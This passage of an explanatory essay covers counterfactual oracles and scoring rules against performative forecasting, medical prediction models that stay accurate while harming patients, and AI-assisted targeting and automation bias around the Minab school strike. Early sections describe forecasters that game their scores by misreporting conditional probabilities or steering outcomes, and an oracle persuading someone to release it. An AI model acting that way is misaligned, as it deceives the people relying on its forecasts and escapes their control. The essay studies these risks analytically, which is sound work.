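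The error can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those people read.

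A forecast's effect on events can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead someone to prevent the predicted harm. For example, a regulator would rather know that a bank will fail unless somebody acts than get a forecast that already assumes a rescue.

The bigger drawback is that people have to give up some answers. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. People can't recover a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The questions also need answers that an automatic system can score without anyone being able to manipulate it. For example, asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment even when they haven't seen the answer. The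 variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only inside the model that the oracle plans with.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. This makes it harder for the oracle to talk someone into releasing it, but such an oracle would still be a bad choice for questions about the bank, because a "yes" could be enough to start a run.

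### Changing the score

Researchers have also looked for scores that reward honest forecasts even when people read all of them. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives this standard guarantee, which holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

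Oesterheld and colleagues show that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. They simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring probabilities were on average a distance of 0.10 from the true ones. For questions with two outcomes, such as whether a bank fails, they can design a scoring rule that makes this error as small as they like if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rule would be hard to use because the penalty for the same mistake is enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as they like.

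Even under the two-outcome rule, the forecaster prefers either the lowest or the highest of the honest forecasts. For the bank, that could mean a forecast of 94%.

Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. Suppose a regulator can lend money to the bank, which has a 50% chance of saving it, or arrange a merger, which has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gives both figures, the regulator lends, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says lending has a 20% chance, the regulator arranges the merger and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the regulator never lends. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the same probabilities in an abstract example and proves that ordinary scoring rules cannot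 guarantee honest forecasts in general.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete, and to score each one by how much it beats the average of the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by making the bank's fate more predictable, because that helps the other forecasters just as much. The regulator believes the more hopeful forecast for each option, so if one forecaster gives lending a false 20% and the other gives the true 50%, the regulator lends and the forecaster that said 20% loses. In a simple simulation, this training prevented manipulation and removed manipulation that models had already learned. Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters won't.

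Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), from the error, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable. The method requires at least two outcomes for each action that people take, so it would work for a large group of similar banks but not for a single one. Forecasts of 5.9%, 50% and 94.1% would all get a perfect score, which leaves the choice between a sound bank and a failed one to chance.

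Designers could make the forecaster favour the sound bank by rewarding it for good outcomes. Boeken and colleagues show that this can work for the regulator, because the forecaster does best when the regulator picks the better option. But a forecaster that addressed depositors directly and was rewarded when the bank survived would be a goal-directed system. It would publish a 0% chance of failure, because that forecast lowers the true chance to 5%, the lowest possible.

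## Medical prediction models that stay accurate while patients do worse

In a hospital, a single doctor can change whether a forecast comes true by acting on it, whereas a bank run takes thousands of depositors who believe the same forecast.

An outcome prediction model estimates a patient's chance of a given health outcome, such as surviving the next six months. Doctors often treat patients with a bad predicted outlook more aggressively, for example by prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. But if a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may save it for people with a good outlook, as they might with ventilators in a pandemic.

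A threshold turns the estimate into a treatment policy in which doctors treat only the patients whose estimates are above it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes how hospitals build thresholds into their software. When a patient's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the software might show a pop-up alert, add the patient to a list for staff to check, or open a ready-made set of orders.

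The model is goal-free because it calculates a number from facts about the patient, and the calculation does not include what the doctor will do with that number. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy based on such a model can harm patients while the model appears to get more accurate.

### Fast and slow tumours

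The main example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to give radiotherapy only to the patients who will live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most from it.

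Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, with these invented chances of surviving six months:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 55% |
| Fast | 50% | 20% |

The centre has always treated everyone, so its records contain only the first column. The model correctly learns that patients with slow tumours have a 60% chance and patients with fast tumours a 50% chance. With a threshold of 55%, the centre now treats only patients with slow tumours.

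To check the model, the centre measures its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

When the centre treats everyone, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which makes 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 60 × 50 = 3,000 of them, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,900, both had the same kind of tumour, so the model ranks them equally and each pair counts as half. The AUC is therefore (3,000 + 2,450) / 9,900, or 0.55.

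Under the new policy, 80 patients survive and 120 die. Of the 9,600 pairs, the model ranks 4,800 correctly and 4,000 are ties, so the AUC rises to 0.71. The same calculation works for the other two possible policies.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors out of 200 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 110 | 0.55 |
| Only slow tumours | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only fast tumours | 105 | 0.53 |
| No one | 75 | 0.69 |

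The new policy leads to 30 extra deaths, yet the model looks much better than before. Treating only the fast tumours would also have halved the number of treatments, but with five extra deaths instead of 30.

If the centre tried both ways of halving treatment and kept the one with the higher AUC, it would choose the one with 25 fewer survivors. The model would still have no goal, but the centre's selection would favour policies that make deaths easier to predict. Population-based training had a similar effect on the simple learners that Krueger and colleagues studied.

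### When a rising AUC is a bad sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define two terms that describe what happened at the centre. A model with a given threshold is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as it was before deployment. It is *harmful* to a group of patients if their outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one.

This meaning of "self-fulfilling" is unusual because only the model's ranking of patients stayed accurate. The model predicted a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survived.

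The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast, and the mix of patients stays the same after deployment. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only one of the two groups defined by the feature, so the new policy changes treatment for just one group.

Two results follow, where "the outcome" is whatever the model predicts:

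- If treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. If treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, it is not.
- The policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting, or gives treatment to a group that it hurts. Otherwise it is not harmful.

Suppose everyone has been getting a treatment that improves survival in both groups. If doctors start reserving it for patients with the better outlook, the other patients will do worse and the AUC will rise. This happens however accurate the model was on past records, so even an excellent result in a test at another hospital can't rule out this harm.

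Accuracy can also fall because a model is helping patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The number of heart attacks drops from 40 to 25, but the two groups are now harder to tell apart, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would have 15 more heart attacks among these patients.

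In this simple setting, someone who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
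| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rising AUC means that the gap between the groups has grown, either because the group with the better outlook has improved or because the other group has got worse. The old policy shows which group's treatment changed. If the cancer centre had treated no one before, treating only the slow tumours would have raised the number of survivors from 75 to 80. The data after deployment would look the same as in the harmful case, with 80 survivors and an AUC of 0.71.

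Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this method for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without proper testing, but don't recommend relying on it for new models. They also think it could change how people interpret poor results, such as those of a widely used sepsis model that other researchers tested in 2021. A low score might mean that the model was bad, or that doctors had acted on its warnings and prevented what it predicted.

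Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for a large grid of made-up situations to see whether harmful, self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions. In one group, treatment could multiply the odds of the outcome by at most 2.5, which would turn a 38% chance into about 60%. Its effect in the other group could be the same, stronger or weaker. Harmful, self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

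So the problem doesn't depend on extreme numbers. But the grid can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how often hospitals resemble each point on it. Real models use many features, and doctors usually treated some patients and not others before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

### Checking the numbers instead of the ranking

A model is calibrated if its estimates match how often the outcome happens. For example, of all the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival, half should survive. Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 50 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 did. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

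A model can also become poorly calibrated because patients are doing better. In the heart attack example, the model predicts 30 heart attacks in the high-risk group, but the drug works, so only 15 happen.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then deploying it has not changed how often the outcome happens in either group. The model's estimates are based on outcomes under the old treatment policy, so they still match only if the outcome is as frequent as before. Each group's treatment therefore either stayed the same or changed in a way that didn't affect how often the outcome happens.

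They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. In their version of the tumour example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours. A centre that treated only fast tumours would spare the other patients the side effects without shortening anyone's life, and the model would stay perfectly calibrated. But that benefit wouldn't show up in the outcome the model predicts.

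Retraining can remove the warning sign. If the centre's engineers respond to the bad calibration by retraining the model on the latest records, it will give patients with fast tumours a 20% chance of survival. The centre still won't treat them, and the next year's results will match the estimates perfectly. The proof above implies that the retrained model has changed nothing, but the comparison is with a year in which 30 extra patients had already died.

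*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. In ECMO, a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the patient's blood. The treatment takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, so a hospital might not offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. In the example, a model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO technology improved in the meantime, nobody would find out that it could now save them.

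Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the regulators' guidance mostly concerns predictive performance. A regulator who looked only at the AUC would see no problem with the harmful tumour model but would worry about the model whose use prevented heart attacks.

### Models that learn from their own success

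Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite kind of loop, in which a model's success makes it look inaccurate. For example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is about to have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

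Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that doctors who act on a model's predictions change the data that future models learn from. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this effect by simulation in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They used the records of 130,000 intensive care patients in New York and Boston, and changed some recorded outcomes to what they might have been if doctors had acted on a model's warnings.

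In the first simulation, a hospital repeatedly retrained a model that predicts death. The researchers always set the alarm to catch 90% of deaths, and they assumed that doctors prevented the death after only one in 20 correct warnings. Even so, after one retraining, the share of surviving patients who triggered false alarms rose from 56% to 73%, and the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The new training data included patients who had dangerous signs but survived, with no information about why. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, which could lead doctors to relax the care that was keeping patients alive.

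Besides saving some patients, the simulation represented neglect by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even when there is little or no neglect, but the figures above include neglect.

In the second simulation, a hospital used one model to prevent kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If the first model's warnings were effective half the time, 185 of those patients survived instead. The new model then wrongly predicted death for 46% of survivors, up from 37%.

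The third simulation ran both models at once. When doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other prediction became out of date. This affected about 1% of the 23,053 predictions when doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, and more than a quarter when they acted on 75%.

*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, an ACP Internist article on the version published in 2023, reports a 9 to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. The first simulation's result is at the upper end of that range.

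Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never retraining, because patients and medical practice change. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts temporarily because the pandemic had changed the pattern of alerts. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose treatment a prediction had changed, and giving the model data that identified them. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored accuracy, and both require hospitals to record when doctors act on a prediction. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, argues that the findings show predictive models need regular maintenance, not that they are unreliable.

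### What has happened to patients

The tumour and ECMO cases are hypothetical. Neither van Amsterdam and colleagues nor Balcarcel and colleagues report a deployed model that stayed accurate while patients died because of it. Vaid and colleagues used real patients' records, but they themselves chose what effects the models would have.

The conditions for this harm exist in practice. Doctors treating small cell lung cancer use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a bad outlook. This is the same kind of policy as the cancer centre's, though it is harmful only if those patients would have benefited from more treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 58 studies of models that predict survival with ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who had received it, and 11 explicitly aimed to help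 doctors decide who should get it. Those models couldn't show how the same patients would have done without ECMO, or how it would have worked for patients doctors had turned down.

Van Geloven and colleagues also describe a model that was meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well in the past, probably because hospitals gave them intensive care, so sending them home could have been deadly. Researchers noticed the problem by examining what the model had learned.

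France nearly made a similar mistake during the pandemic. In a British statistical model, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model counted lung disease separately, which hid some of the harm that smoking does. The researchers warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but French policymakers at first read it that way and almost left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

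*When Predictions Shape Reality* cites resuscitation decisions as a case where researchers have observed self-fulfilling prophecies affecting survival. There is detailed evidence on a related decision that doctors make using their own judgement, which is whether to keep a patient on life support. Many people are still in a coma after doctors restart their heart. If the doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm their prediction.

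In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 cardiac arrest patients. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, their organs failed or their heart stopped again, so nobody could know whether longer or more intensive treatment would have saved them. The researchers asked 38 specialists to review these cases. In 913 of them, at least one specialist thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital if life support had continued. All the reviewers agreed on this in only 227 cases. In 203 cases, at least one put the chance at 10% or more.

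These are specialists' opinions about recoveries that nobody observed, and the specialists knew that the patients had died. The opinions suggest that doctors' pessimism probably causes some deaths, but they don't show how many.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 coma patients in Germany whose doctors had not withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. A single bad sign in the first week could mislead. For example, five of 29 patients who later did well had no pupil or corneal reflexes at that stage. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days was doing well a year later. The study is small, but it suggests that doctors can avoid much of the danger by waiting and by combining several tests.

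### Predicting the effect of each treatment

The cancer centre needed to know how much radiotherapy would help each patient, but its model estimated how long patients would live if the centre kept treating them as before. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that a model for treatment decisions should estimate the patient's risk under each option. If the centre had known the survival rates with and without radiotherapy for each tumour type, it would have seen that radiotherapy adds 5 percentage points for slow tumours and 30 for fast ones. If it could treat only 100 people, it would have chosen patients with fast tumours.

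But the centre can't learn this from its own records, because it has never left anyone untreated. Even if it had, the untreated patients might have differed from the others in ways that also affected their survival. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. It gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs a 15% chance of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to say that she doesn't take the drugs lowers the figure to 11%. People who take these drugs are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model doesn't include, so the lower figure doesn't mean that she should stop taking them.

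Ignoring treatment doesn't solve the problem. British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Some people in its data began taking statins during those ten years, so a patient might get a low score because similar people later took the drug the doctor is considering.

Randomised trials avoid this bias because they assign treatment at random, but they are often small and leave out many kinds of patient. Researchers can also use ordinary records and adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, but this works only if the records include those reasons.

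*When Predictions Shape Reality* mentions that the missing data could also come from withholding the recommended treatment from some patients. The counterfactual oracle is similar, in that it learns only from answers that nobody reads. Withholding treatment is much more harmful than leaving a few answers unread, because some of the patients might have needed the treatment.

### Testing whether deployment helps

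A model that predicts the effects of treatment correctly may still not help if doctors ignore it or act too late. The most direct test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or wards and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best evidence that deployment is safe. Comparing patients before and after deployment is easier, but other changes at the hospital could explain any difference. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that randomised trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

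Some deployed models have done well in trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For about half of them, the hospital's software displayed a warning and automatically notified a pharmacist. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They spent a median of 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days under standard care. In a trial at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

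These alerts prompt staff to do more for high-risk patients, whereas the cancer centre's policy took treatment away. A mistaken alert may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but it doesn't deny anyone a treatment they need. Patients without an alert could still suffer if staff paid them less attention, and Vaid and colleagues included this kind of neglect in their simulation.

Most research still measures only how accurate these models are. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts looked at what happened to patients when hospitals used the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues write that few of the many models for intensive care have improved patients' outcomes.

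*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for another trial, which will test a system that predicts cardiac arrest in several South Korean hospitals. Groups of patients or wards will switch to the system at different times and in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Researchers can then compare groups that already have the system with groups still waiting for it, which helps them separate its effect from other changes over the same period.

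## Targeting software whose suggestions a person approves

A military commander can refuse a target that software suggests, just as hospital staff can ignore a sepsis alert. Karnofsky thought a program that displays a plan was safer than one that carries it out, because a person would look at the plan first. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces used software of this kind, the Maven Smart System, to choose what to bomb. On the first day of the war, a missile strike killed more than 150 people at a primary school.

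### What Maven does and who approves a strike

Maven is a military planning program from the software company Palantir. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, describes how Maven takes in data from surveillance, sensors, intelligence and logistics and shows commanders the results on a dashboard. While the United States was planning the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American version runs partly on Anthropic's language model Claude.

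The Decoder, citing The Guardian, adds that Maven recommends a weapon for each target, based on weapon stocks and how each weapon has performed against similar targets. It also uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal.

Maven is a tool because it displays proposals and leaves the decision to people. Outsiders can't inspect it, so they can't confirm that it is goal-free. But it could pass on a wrong target without having a goal, just as a route planner with an old map can send drivers to a bridge that no longer exists.

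People have to approve every target, whether or not AI suggested it. Someone nominates the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it. The commander is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

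According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, American doctrine requires officers to check that a target's data is current instead of accepting an old label from a database. Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command. But if the officers and lawyers rely on Maven's own assessment, they are no longer an independent check on it.

### One approval every 86 seconds

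American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war, Defense One (2026) reported from military fact sheets. One person approving 1,000 targets in a day, without breaks, would have 86 seconds for each. By 11 March the total had reached 5,500, an average of about 400 a day after the first day, or one every three and a half minutes.

These figures count strikes, though, and the approvals may have come much earlier. In the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that planning against this set of targets took months and in some cases years. The time for each target depends heavily on how many people share the work and when they start. The staffing in these examples is invented:

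| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One person, working for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten people, each working for 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| Fifty people, each working for 12 hours | 36 minutes |
| One person, working ten hours a day for 90 days | 54 minutes |

Extra reviewers don't help with a step that only one person can perform. If fifty analysts spent 36 minutes on each target, but one commander had to approve all 1,000 on the same day, the commander would have only 86 seconds for each. The commander could delegate some approvals or approve targets in batches, but a batch approval depends almost entirely on the analysts' work.

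Starting the review early gives reviewers more time, but their information may be out of date when the war begins. Someone then has to check the targets again, possibly in a hurry. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets in Iran may not have had this second check, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks just before the campaign.

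The public doesn't know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many targets came from Maven. Knowing how many suggestions the reviewers rejected would be especially useful, because if they rejected almost none, either the suggestions were extremely good or the reviewers were missing most of the bad ones.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Parents were on their way to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, lower than the 168 state media had reported earlier.

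The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and gained its own entrances and a play area. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American target database, reportedly still labelled it as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to set coordinates without checking it against recent images.

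The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. News organisations reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces at fault, and munitions experts identified an American Tomahawk missile in a video of a strike next to the school. Airwars records that, as of June, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. President Trump said that month that he didn't think the United States had done it.

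An analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years before the strike, according to an American official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation. Agencies didn't share the information properly, and the people who developed the targets didn't know it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. He asked why and requested answers by 14 August.

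The database may also have contained warnings. CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources in a later CNN story, carried by Egypt Independent, said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Three of CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said the warnings had repeatedly called for someone to verify the information again. These sources are anonymous, and the military has not published evidence that would confirm or refute their claims.

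The military also keeps lists of places it must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that people there knew the lists were out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work on updating the lists.

In July, lawmakers called for the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

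### Whether the software played a part

O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The evidence for reliance on AI as a cause is much weaker than the evidence for outdated intelligence. According to Just Security, investigators were looking into a possible error by an AI-assisted system, but officials called this unlikely. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this site hadn't already been on a list.

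Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

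Maven might have had nothing to do with the choice of the school. Or it might have taken the old DIA label and displayed it as a ranked target, with exact coordinates that did not show whether the label was still correct. Just Security points out that the software would not have created the error in that case, but could have made it look more trustworthy.

Maven may instead have worked perfectly and contributed only by speeding up the campaign. Gwern's argument about tools that wait for humans implies that commanders would then be tempted to cut the checking. CNN's sources describe a rush of this kind but attribute it to the commanders, who might have hurried just as much without Maven.

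More time would have saved the school only if reviewers had used it to look at new information. A lawyer who spent an hour on a file that listed the building as part of a naval base would probably still have approved the strike. Kaine's account suggests that something like this happened, since the military supposedly confirmed the target repeatedly. Like the man who never asked whether his fusion generator could become a bomb, the reviewers had nothing in front of them that prompted the right question.

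### How people use machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied it outside the military, often in medicine, where they can compare people's answers with the truth.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale for signs of cancer. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more X-rays, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion.

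| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group misread more than half of the X-rays when the suggestion was wrong. These people were doing their own job and could see the image, while an officer who sees only a label and coordinates has less information to check a suggestion against.

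Chatbots can have the same effect on people who know that chatbots make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The study is small, and it compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any.

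*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries performed the military task of identifying aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer's judgment worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

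A reviewer's task is also harder when mistakes are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment, which did not involve AI, where people looked for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

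Suppose that ten of 1,000 suggested targets are civilian buildings. If a reviewer misses 30% of them, three will remain on the list. If three people reviewed each target in turn and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same building only about 3% of the time (0.3³). But if all three relied on the same outdated record, the second and third would catch almost nothing that the first missed. Better software would make fewer wrong suggestions, but that could also make each reviewer less alert.

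### When a reviewer catches the mistake

People may still be useful as reviewers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

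Across all the experiments, combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In another, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. The people who knew about birds could apparently tell when to overrule the AI, while those reading hotel reviews often overruled it when it was right.

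The best argument for keeping people in charge of targeting is that they can know things the software doesn't, as the analyst who recognised the school did. Human review worked on that occasion, but there was a failure in the system for recording the correction and making sure that later reviewers saw it.

The way software presents its advice also affects how often people blindly agree with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an imperfect AI. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and others had to wait for its suggestion. These designs reduced blind agreement more than adding an explanation did. People also liked them less, which is a problem for any organisation that wants its staff to work quickly.

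The equivalent for targeting would be to show an analyst a recent image without the database label and ask what the building is. An analyst might well have recognised the school in Minab from its coloured walls and sports field. This check takes extra time for every target, and it wouldn't work for a building whose use can't be seen from above.

Software could also do part of the checking, by comparing each target with public maps, which already marked the school, or by blocking a target from being sent for approval if nobody had verified it recently. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. A block would have to be harder to bypass than the warnings CNN's sources described.

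A person can sometimes still stop a strike after approving it. Witnesses in Minab describe a second missile that hit children and teachers who had taken shelter after the first, and some accounts mention a third. Just Security asks whether anyone looked at the results of the first missile before the others arrived. If the military had launched them all together, the person who approved the strike might have had no later chance to stop it.

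### Strikes without AI

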